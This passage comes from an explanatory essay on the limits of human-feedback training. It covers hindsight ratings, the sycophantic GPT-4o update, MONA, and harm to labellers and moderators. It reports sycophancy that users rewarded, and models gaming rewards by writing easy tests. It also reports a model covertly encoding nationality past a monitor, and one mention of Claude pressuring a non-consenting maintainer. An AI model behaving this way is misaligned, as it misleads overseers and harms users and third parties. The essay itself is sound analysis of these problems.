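Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings come closer to the true long-term benefit as hindsight covers more time. Suppose each step brings a benefit between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the total benefit is at most 10. A rater who sees only the first 10 steps could misjudge the difference between two AIs by up to about 3.5, while one who sees 50 steps could misjudge it by up to about 0.05. But the proof covers only what raters miss by stopping early, not errors in the simulation. A simulation that runs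 50 steps ahead will probably contain many more errors than one that checks a television's resolution.

### Tests of hindsight ratings

To measure how well customers really did, the team gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that failed the requirement. For a suitable item, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable item cost $400 would score 400/500 = 0.8.

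The chatbots were small Llama models, and a larger Llama model played both the customer and the simulator. The larger model, rather than people, made the 10,000 training comparisons for each task. One chatbot trained with PPO on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the customers' score to 0.18. The customers' score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own underlying model served as the simulator. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered real benefit when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses.

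The team then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people, who each played a customer in one of 10 scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
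| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is good evidence for the critics' charge. Before people knew the outcome, they rated a chatbot that served them well almost the same as one that served them badly. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

The shop was an especially favourable setting for hindsight, though, because the chatbot knew everything about the products, the customer knew almost nothing, and success depended on a single stated requirement. A developer with the same product list could also have penalised false claims directly, without simulating purchases. Hindsight would be more useful for advice about a career or a marriage, where no such list exists, but the outcomes of that advice are much harder to simulate.

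It is also unclear how closely the model's ratings during training matched those people would have given. In a separate test, the model's choice between two shops matched the majority choice of 30 people in all 10 scenarios. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only 80% of the time would still do so in all 10 scenarios about 11% of the time.

Liang and colleagues report a failure that partial hindsight cannot easily correct. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. That purchase would score 0.81, but the customer would never learn about the cheaper one and so would have no reason to mark the chatbot down.

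### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known example from a real product is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it had noticed a problem, so it changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

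The update added users' ratings to the reward and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, the episode is not a clean test of the ratings' effect.

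The episode is better evidence of how a company can miss sycophancy. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Someone who enjoys flattery will probably rate it highly in a trial as well as in training, so this check shared a weakness with the new reward signal. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later said it was wrong to launch despite the doubts some of these testers had raised.

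In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. A few days later, it published a fuller account with more specific changes. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release even if users liked the model, the release process would include sycophancy tests, and volunteers might try some models early. OpenAI also decided to take its testers' impressions more seriously. These changes supplement users' immediate reactions with tests and other human judgments, but none requires waiting to see the later consequences.

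### How people rate flattery that affects them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on how flattery affects those who receive it, which OpenAI's account doesn't measure. The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

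In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of chat. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral in style, or whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

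Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher, or roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

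The experiments measured intentions just after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. They also compared a sycophantic chatbot with a non-sycophantic one, so some of the difference may come from the latter making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody had heard the other side, so the researchers could not tell which participants owed an apology.

The researchers also did not ask participants for another rating weeks later, though this might not have changed the result. Hindsight improves a rating only if the rater can recognise a bad consequence and connect it to the advice. A customer can see that a television lacks 8K, but someone whose friendship ends after a quarrel may still blame the friend and remain grateful to the chatbot that agreed with them.

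### Asking people again later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people for ratings twice, using a browser extension called BITE. It requests the first rating after a chatbot conversation on one of nine practical topics, such as travel or shopping, and the second when the user opens a related email. For example, someone who asked ChatGPT where to go on holiday might rate the advice again when they open the booking confirmation.

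Eight people used BITE for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in each pair an average of 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 cases and rose in 3, and ratings of clarity fell in 29 and never rose. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

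Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, and if none had really changed and the tests were independent, at least one would reach the usual 0.05 threshold about 23% of the time. Ratings that start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall than to rise. A related email doesn't prove that the person acted on the chatbot's advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the later ratings were more accurate or instead reflected changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious. The study shows that collecting later ratings is feasible but gives only weak evidence that they are better.

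### The case for training on long-term well-being

Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should go further and make people's long-term well-being an explicit aim of training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every major provider to offer at least one opt-in mode with this aim. They accept that immediate preferences work well for tasks such as coding and summarising, but they worry about personal advice, where a good mentor sometimes has to say what a person doesn't want to hear.

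One example is a user who keeps asking an AI whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, and a rater would probably approve of it. But if the user hears it every evening for two months, they may take longer to look honestly at the situation. Rating each answer separately would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the repetition.

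Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on longer-term effects. The first, which takes the fewest resources, is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. Developers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The second takes more resources and involves training a model to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. The third takes the most, because it involves following people over time and comparing whole series of conversations by how much regret or clarity they led to.

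Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, extend the concern to skills, relationships and people's sense of control over their lives. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. A doctor who rated the system each day might have been satisfied throughout. The Google-led team attributes such effects to how people use AI and the institutions around them, as well as to training on ratings.

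Companies first designed recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, to increase clicks and likes. Researchers and companies later recognised that these often diverge from users' longer-term interests. Many platforms responded by aiming for long-term value, but they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back, and people also come back to things they are addicted to. Considering later consequences therefore helps only if the developer measures the right thing.

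### Delay, unclear causes, privacy and paternalism

The most practical objection is delay. If advice about changing careers takes two years to prove good or bad, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. The result might still help train its successor, but it would concern answers that the new model may no longer give.

The causes of later outcomes are also hard to identify. Someone's life satisfaction after a year depends on their health, job and family as well as on hundreds of conversations with a chatbot. If one answer changed it by a hundredth of its standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, a developer would need about 160,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a year with one model instead of another made a difference ten times as large, about 1,600 people per group would be enough. Long-term measurement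 therefore seems much more practical for choosing which model to release than for rating individual answers.

Following people over time also means collecting sensitive information. BITE keeps a record of the websites a person visits on their own computer, and asks permission before sharing the part covering the time between the two ratings. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Anderson and colleagues agree that long-term measurement should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already train on signals such as engagement, and that this training can also affect people's lives over time without anyone checking how.

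The objection about paternalism would remain even if measurement were easy. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good life, and people disagree about whether ambition matters more than contentment, or whether someone should stay in an unhappy marriage for the sake of the children. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the AI acts as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks through problems with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The AI would explain its disagreements, and the user could always overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels would still steer people.

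This is a good answer when advice affects only the user, but a weaker one when it affects someone else. Denton and colleagues point out that what benefits one person may harm others, so developers have to decide whose welfare counts. In the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, an apology might help the other person more than it helps the user. A user who chooses the concierge does not have that person's consent.

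An AI can also influence later ratings. A chatbot that someone talks to every day could persuade them that a bad decision was a good one, which would reduce the regret they report without improving their life. Training that rewards favorable long-term reports could encourage this.

### A short-sighted judge and a short-sighted optimiser

That danger comes from how far ahead the AI is trained to seek reward, which is separate from how far ahead the rater looks. A short-sighted rater judges an answer without considering or knowing its consequences. Training is short-sighted when it optimises each of the AI's steps only for that step's reward, not for later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining short-sighted training with a far-sighted rater as a safeguard.

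Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that follow from it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, the AI learns to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This encourages useful planning, but it also encourages steps whose only benefit is to make later cheating easier. In MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, the AI learns to maximise

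r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for writing valid tests and another for passing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the program then earns 1 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training credits simple tests with 1.9 and thorough tests with 1.5, so it favours simple tests. MONA credits each with only 0.9, so it doesn't favour the simple ones. In the real experiment, ordinary training produced tests that were too easy. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs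 that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality indirectly, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

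Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from the rewritten application, and based approval of the rewrite on that decision rather than on the text. When they did this, the smuggling came back. This is why they disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. They accept that RLHS addresses sycophancy, but argue that rewarding an AI for outcomes can teach it to produce good-looking outcomes by means that nobody understands. They would rather have the overseer judge plans in advance and deal with sycophancy in other ways.

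MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. The AI can also still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. And it will fail to learn some excellent strategies that people don't understand in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that looked sensible would have discouraged it. For these reasons, and because the models of early 2025 posed limited danger, the team did not recommend using MONA on them. The team's experiments used two-step tasks and a simple grid world, so they don't show how much performance a modern agent would lose over hundreds of steps.

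The disagreement about hindsight partly reflects different tasks. Someone can check a shopping chatbot's advice against a product list, and the chatbot has little opportunity to interfere, so rating the outcome seems better than rating what the chatbot promised. An agent that runs a company's accounts for a month could influence the figures people use to judge it, so rewarding it for those figures is riskier.

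Developers might show raters how earlier advice turned out, then ask them to judge new advice without seeing its outcome. This would improve the raters' foresight without directly rewarding the AI for results. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that better forecasting can bring back the same problem. If an overseer used a prediction market to judge the rewritten loan applications, traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing that it cheated.

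## Whether people must be exposed to harmful outputs

If developers wait to see how bad advice turns out, somebody has to follow it first. Ordinary ratings expose people to harm more routinely. To teach a model not to describe child abuse, or to build a filter that catches such descriptions, a developer needs labelled examples, and somebody has to read them to label them. Red teamers also see harmful outputs whenever they succeed in making a model produce them.

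Suppose a developer wants three raters to label each of 100,000 items, and 10% of the items are disturbing. People will then read something disturbing 30,000 times. Using one rater per item would cut this to 10,000, but nobody would catch that rater's slips. Adding raters, the usual remedy for random error, therefore multiplies exposure. Hiring more people spreads the exposure without reducing the total. Thirty workers would see 1,000 disturbing items each, and 300 would see 100 each. Software that could reliably sort 80% of the disturbing items would cut the total to 6,000, though people would first have to label the examples used to train it.

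Labellers and red teamers have usually agreed to work with harmful outputs for pay. Users come across these outputs while doing something else, and their reactions may become training data. A robot that learns by trial and error can hurt people nearby who have never used it.

### The Kenyan workers behind ChatGPT's filter

TIME magazine reported the best-known case of harm to labellers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers, who spoke anonymously. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. About three dozen workers there labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to stop toxic text from reaching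 users. It also used the work to help remove such text from training data.

The workers sorted text into categories, and much of it seemed to come from the internet. They were not comparing a model's answers, so their labels were not preference ratings. A developer who gave up RLHF might still want labels like these for a filter, so the case is weak evidence against human feedback in particular. It is more useful as evidence of what can happen to people who read such material for a living.

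All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about bestiality in front of a child, and told Perrigo that a week of such passages left him disturbed by Friday. Sama disputed much of what the workers and documents indicated about their conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
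| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

The dispute about workload matters because the passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who labels 250 of them in a shift has just over two minutes for each, while one who labels 70 has nearly eight. The workers said that pressure to be productive also kept them from counselling.

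OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. It also called this kind of classification necessary for reducing violent and sexual material in training data.

The work may have been necessary, but the labellers could have been paid more. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, at a rate of $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The most junior labellers took home at most $1.44 an hour. If all the money had gone on hours at the contract rate, it would have covered 16,000 hours, and giving every labeller another $1.44 an hour would have cost about $23,000 plus tax.

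Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months ahead of schedule, after a separate pilot that began in February 2022. For the pilot, Sama collected sexual and violent images and delivered 1,400 of them to OpenAI. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Sama employees told Perrigo that managers also attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME story about the Facebook moderators Sama employed.

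### The lawsuit against Scale AI

More recent complaints concern work that is closer to human feedback. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that contract workers filed a proposed class action, Schuster v. Scale AI, against Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem on 17 January 2025. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers, and its contractors, known as taskers, work on the Outlier platform.

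ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* describes the allegations of the six plaintiffs. One says she had to look for disturbing images and write prompts about them. For the category "Sex Related Crimes", she found a picture of a woman with her arms tied and was told to write prompts such as one asking how to hurt the woman. Another plaintiff says they answered questions from real people, some of whom were suicidal. The plaintiffs say the companies did not warn them what the work involved, ignored requests for psychological help and retaliated against people who raised concerns. They report nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

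The plaintiffs are suing for negligence and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, a law firm's guide for employers, they also allege "moral injury", the damage that can follow when people act against their deeply held values. Some say they had to hold hours-long conversations with the AI while it kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios.

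Scale denies wrongdoing. Best of AI's *Scale AI is facing a third worker lawsuit in about a month*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that a spokesperson criticised the plaintiffs' law firm and said that Scale complies with the law and has safeguards for workers. The case was still undecided when Workforce Bulletin described it in 2025, so the plaintiffs' claims remain allegations.

King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that a San Francisco court gave preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund for people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. That settlement is from a different case than this one, about wages and whether Scale had wrongly classified its workers as independent contractors. Contractor status still matters for workers exposed to harmful outputs, because contractors often have no health benefits to pay for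 therapy.

The objection about exposure applies to only one part of the work that goes into training a model. Professionals who write grading criteria for financial analyses, for example, do not normally have to read about torture. Developers can treat the work that involves exposure differently from the rest.

### How much harm the exposure does

Four interviews and six plaintiffs can show that serious harm is possible, but not how common it is. The closest evidence on how common it is comes from surveys of content moderators, who decide whether posts and images break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 160 moderators at one international entertainment company, about 80% of the roughly 200 it employed. This high response rate is an advantage over earlier surveys, which recruited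 anonymously online and may have over-represented people whom the work had hurt.

Of the moderators, 28.7% said they saw distressing content daily. On a questionnaire about the past week, 24.4% of all the moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third reached the score that the researchers associate with clinical depression.

After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, moderators exposed to distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher for distress, on a scale from 0 to 40, than those exposed less than monthly. They also scored 8.9 points higher for secondary trauma (trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering), on a scale from 17 to 85. Both gaps are substantial, at roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

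Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but their figures look more like a single jump at daily exposure. People exposed daily scored 4.5 points higher on distress and 8.7 points higher on secondary trauma than people exposed weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group differed from people exposed less often by only about 0.2 points on either scale. If exposure causes the distress, keeping people from seeing such material every day might help a lot.

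The survey can't show that exposure to distressing content harmed the moderators' mental health. It questioned each moderator only once, and it asked about content that they themselves found distressing, so someone who was already depressed may have found more things distressing and reported more exposure. It had no comparison group doing other work for similar pay, and the people the job had harmed most may already have left. More encouragingly, half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support said their well-being had improved since the move.

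The results apply only roughly to AI labelling. Both jobs involve repeatedly deciding whether content is acceptable, and 76.9% of the moderators saw hate speech, which AI labellers also read. But moderators often look at images of real victims, while an AI labeller may be reading invented text, which could be easier to forget. On the other hand, moderators see a lot of spam and other dull material, whereas Sama's teams specialised in abuse, hate or violence. An AI company could learn more by giving its own raters the same survey, ideally before they start the work and again a few months later.

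### Red teamers

Labellers read harmful passages that already exist, but red teamers have to get the model to write new ones, often by pretending to be the kind of person who would want them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this work "interactional labor". For example, a red teamer might adopt the outlook and coded language of white supremacists to find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda, record how harmful the result is, and then start again.

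Taking part in something may hurt people in ways that watching it doesn't. Pendse and colleagues point to research on soldiers who killed in war and on slaughterhouse workers, but these are distant comparisons, because a red teamer knows that nobody is being hurt. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. There was some stress even when she communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her.

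There is little direct evidence of how the work affects red teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite interviews and press accounts in which red teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD. They also cite an Anthropic study that measured its red teamers' well-being and found that they felt positively about their tasks. These findings may not conflict, since the people and tasks differed. Pendse and colleagues argue mainly from parallels with other jobs, such as acting and conflict photography, and do not estimate how many red teamers are harmed.

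Safer models may make the role-play worse for red teamers. If one attempt in 10 succeeds, a team needs about 1,000 attempts to collect 100 harmful outputs. If one in 1,000 succeeds, it needs about 100,000. The red teamers then see less harmful output per hour, but they spend far longer playing an abuser or a terrorist to collect the same number. Developers can have another model make most of these attempts, and researchers have tried this kind of automation. People are still likely to be better at thinking of kinds of harm that nobody has listed, because they can draw on their experience and expertise.

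### Whether protective measures work

Some platforms let moderators blur images or turn them grey. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026) on people recruited online, few of whom had moderated content before. In the first experiment, 309 participants judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against rules modelled on Facebook's. The researchers randomly gave them normal, grey or blurred versions.

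The task made people more anxious and worsened their mood, and neither blurring the images nor removing their colour had a detectable effect on either. Participants then read neutral articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. The group that saw blurred images had about 42% more of these intrusive memories than the group that saw normal ones, though a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. People in the blurred group said they had tried hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help.

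In the second experiment, 365 participants chose their own format, as moderators often can. Seventy per cent chose normal images, and those who chose grey or blurred ones had no significant advantage in mood or anxiety. This result is harder to interpret, because people who expect to be upset may be more likely to choose blurring, which could hide a real benefit. Each experiment also involved only one short session, so blurring might still help over months of work. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier study of working moderators, which found that two weeks of grey images improved positive mood while two weeks of blurred ones reduced it. Neither format changed negative feelings.

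Blurring is little help to people who label text. A worker can judge whether a blurred photograph shows a dead body, but has to be able to read a paragraph to judge it.

Another approach is to train people to cope. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers at the outsourcing company TaskUs, who followed 311 of its moderators in a resilience programme over 18 months. The programme's sessions taught practical skills such as calming the nervous system. TaskUs ran them during paid working time, and attendance was between 80% and 90%. The company also screened applicants for psychological suitability before hiring them.

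Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly between the first three months of employment and 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and resilience fell by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 40. The researchers, who all work for the company that runs the programme, describe the results as consistent with a protective effect.

The study had no control group, so the results would also be consistent with a programme that did nothing. The researchers say withholding support from some moderators would have been unethical, but they could have compared two versions of the programme, as they suggest for future studies.

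Only 131 of the 311 moderators also completed the final survey. The published averages imply that these 131 started with a secondary stress score of about 20.2, while the other 180 started at about 21.8. By the second measurement, the averages were 20.4 and 22.3. The gap might be due to chance, and some of the 180 had joined too late to take the final survey. But if stressed workers were more likely to quit, the results from those who remained would make the job look less harmful than it is.

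The evidence that counselling helps is mixed. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, moderators who used their employer's well-being services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but their distress was not significantly lower. Moderators who doubted that the service was confidential had much more secondary trauma and distress. That could mean distrust keeps people from getting help, or that distressed people trust their employer less. Either way, an employer can improve confidentiality at little cost.

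Consent, pay and shorter hours are easier to justify, because the case for them doesn't depend on a disputed psychological effect. People should know what a job involves before they accept it, and Workforce Bulletin advises employers to tell workers what they will see and let them opt out. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources when describing its work with outside red teamers.

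Workers' consent to handle harmful content means less if they would lose much of their pay by refusing. Sama's junior labellers earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of around $70 for working with explicit content. Anyone who opted out of that work stood to lose more than a quarter of their combined pay. When Sama ended the project to spare its employees, some objected that they relied on the work to provide for their families. Higher basic pay would make it easier to refuse, while a larger bonus for disturbing work might make it harder.

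Nobody has tested well whether limits on exposure should spread disturbing items across the week or concentrate them on fewer days. Suppose 30 workers share the 30,000 exposures over 10 weeks. Each could read 20 disturbing items every working day, or 100 on one day a week and none on the others. The link between daily exposure and worse outcomes in the moderator survey suggests that the second schedule might be better, but the survey recorded how often people saw distressing content, not how much they saw each time. A company could compare the two schedules by assigning workers to them at random, without withholding support from anyone.

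### Users of released models

Users don't have an employer to give them counselling or limit their hours. Harmful replies also affect them directly. A labeller who reads a reply encouraging suicide may find it upsetting, but a user who receives the same reply may be suicidal. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, validated users' doubts.

Users are exposed to harmful outputs when they read a model's replies, whether or not they rate them. But collecting ratings can add to the danger. A developer may release a model too early because it expects users to find the faults. If the developer trains on the ratings, the model may also learn to please users in ways that harm them, as models did in the experiments with simulated users.

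Testing before release can't fully prevent harmful outputs from reaching users. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has a 37% chance of seeing none. Ten million real conversations would produce about 1,000 dangerous replies. The same would be true of a model trained without human ratings. Developers can reduce the number by testing the riskiest subjects more heavily, releasing to a small group first and withdrawing a model quickly if something goes wrong. They can also tell users when they are part of a trial and exclude people who seem to be in crisis.

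### Machines that learn by trial

The problem is starkest for physical machines. An ordinary reinforcement learning system learns that an action is bad by trying it. This is acceptable in a simulation, but a real car that leaves the road could kill someone. Raters can't prevent this if they judge only what the machine has already done.

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST, a method in which people rate behaviour the machine has not carried out. Developers first collect data on how the surroundings respond to actions and train a model to predict what will happen next. The system uses that model to create imaginary clips of behaviour, a person labels them with rewards, and a reward model learns from the labels. The machine starts acting on the reward model only after this stage, so it can learn that driving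 off the road is bad without leaving the road.

The system doesn't create clips at random, because most would teach it nothing. It looks for clips that the current reward model scores very high or very low, clips unlike any it has seen, and clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree. The low-scoring ones help it learn what a disaster looks like, and the high-scoring ones can reveal openings for reward hacking. To choose a clip τ, it maximises

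J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the clip should be, p is the probability the prediction model gives to it, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clip of a robot arm swinging close to a person has J = 5 and log p = −10, while a clip of the arm passing through a wall has J = 8 and log p = −60. If λ is 0.1, the first clip scores 4 and the second 2, so the person rates the realistic danger. If λ is 0.01, the scores are 4.9 and 7.4, and the person wastes time on something that can't happen.

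The 2019 experiments used simulated users in a simple navigation task and a racing game. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) then tried the method with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors first controlled the agent safely in a three-dimensional virtual world to supply data for the prediction model, then gave feedback on imagined behaviour. The resulting agent, whose task was to collect objects, behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

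A tenth is much better, but with a real machine it could still mean injuries. The method also depends on predictions about situations that the safe data may not contain. A model trained without examples of robots falling downstairs may predict that a robot will glide off the top step. This may not matter if raters mark the robot down for approaching the edge, because the prediction only has to be accurate up to that point. It matters more when the danger is invisible, as when a robot's grip slowly weakens a glass container. Simulating the outcomes of advice has a similar weakness.

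Some software agents can also affect people outside a test. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude pressured a software maintainer who was a real person and had not agreed to take part. Developers can instead run such tests in a closed copy of the internet. If the copy really is closed, it serves the same purpose as the imagined clips in ReQueST.

Simulating a car crash avoids the physical danger of a real one, but simulation doesn't protect labellers from harmful text. A labeller who rates a simulated description of child abuse still has to read it.

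### Which exposure developers could avoid

People can hardly avoid reading some harmful material as long as they decide what counts as harmful. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw contains no answer. Software can sort the obvious cases, but a person has to read cases like that one to decide whether they count as harmful.

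Developers mostly decide how many people read such material and how often. In the example with 30,000 exposures, the developer could give the 10,000 disturbing items to an AI rater and have three people check one in 20 of its verdicts, which would leave 1,500 exposures. This would be worthwhile only if the AI rater is accurate enough. Companies that need the same labels could also share them, where the law allows, instead of each paying new people to read similar passages. New kinds of harm would still require new labels, and people would probably have to red team for harms that automated attacks don't find.

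Employers control the rest, since a company can train a filter or a reward model without paying $1.32 an hour, hiding the nature of the work or leaving a request for a therapist unanswered. Asking for human ratings doesn't create the risk to people near a robot either, since ReQueST uses ratings to reduce that risk.

The exposure premise is therefore a strong argument for using fewer raters and protecting them better, but a weak one for abandoning human feedback. Cutting back on labelling could also move the harm to users. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 contains something toxic that a filter would have caught, users will see 30,000 toxic outputs in three days, as many as the labellers saw in the whole project. Most of those users will see only one, while each of the 30 labellers saw 1,000, so the benefit of labelling to users doesn't cancel what the company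 owes the labellers.

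## Whether people must be able to understand the outputs

The workers who labelled violent passages for OpenAI could understand what they were reading, but someone rating a 3,000-line program or a new mathematical proof often can't. Critics argue that human feedback stops working in such cases. Whether they are right depends on what human feedback requires of raters.

People might have to understand the output unaided, by following every step and seeing why it is right. They might only have to check it with help, for example by confirming a mistake that someone else points out. Or it might be enough to observe the results, as a patient can report that a headache has gone without knowing any pharmacology.

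In RLHF, the reward model is trained on which output a rater preferred, not on how the rater chose, so ratings are useful as long as raters pick the better output more often than the worse one. Someone who can't follow a chess program's moves can still rank two chess programs by watching which one wins. Raters therefore don't always need to understand outputs unaided.

But observing results is enough only when they appear soon and reveal what matters. A program with a security hole may run exactly like a safe one until an attacker finds the hole. When the results don't show whether an output is good, somebody has to inspect the output itself. If raters can't do that alone, human feedback works only if they get enough help to do it.

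### Outputs that look alike

Suppose program A is safe and program B has a security hole, but they look equally good to raters. The gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is then 0, which gives

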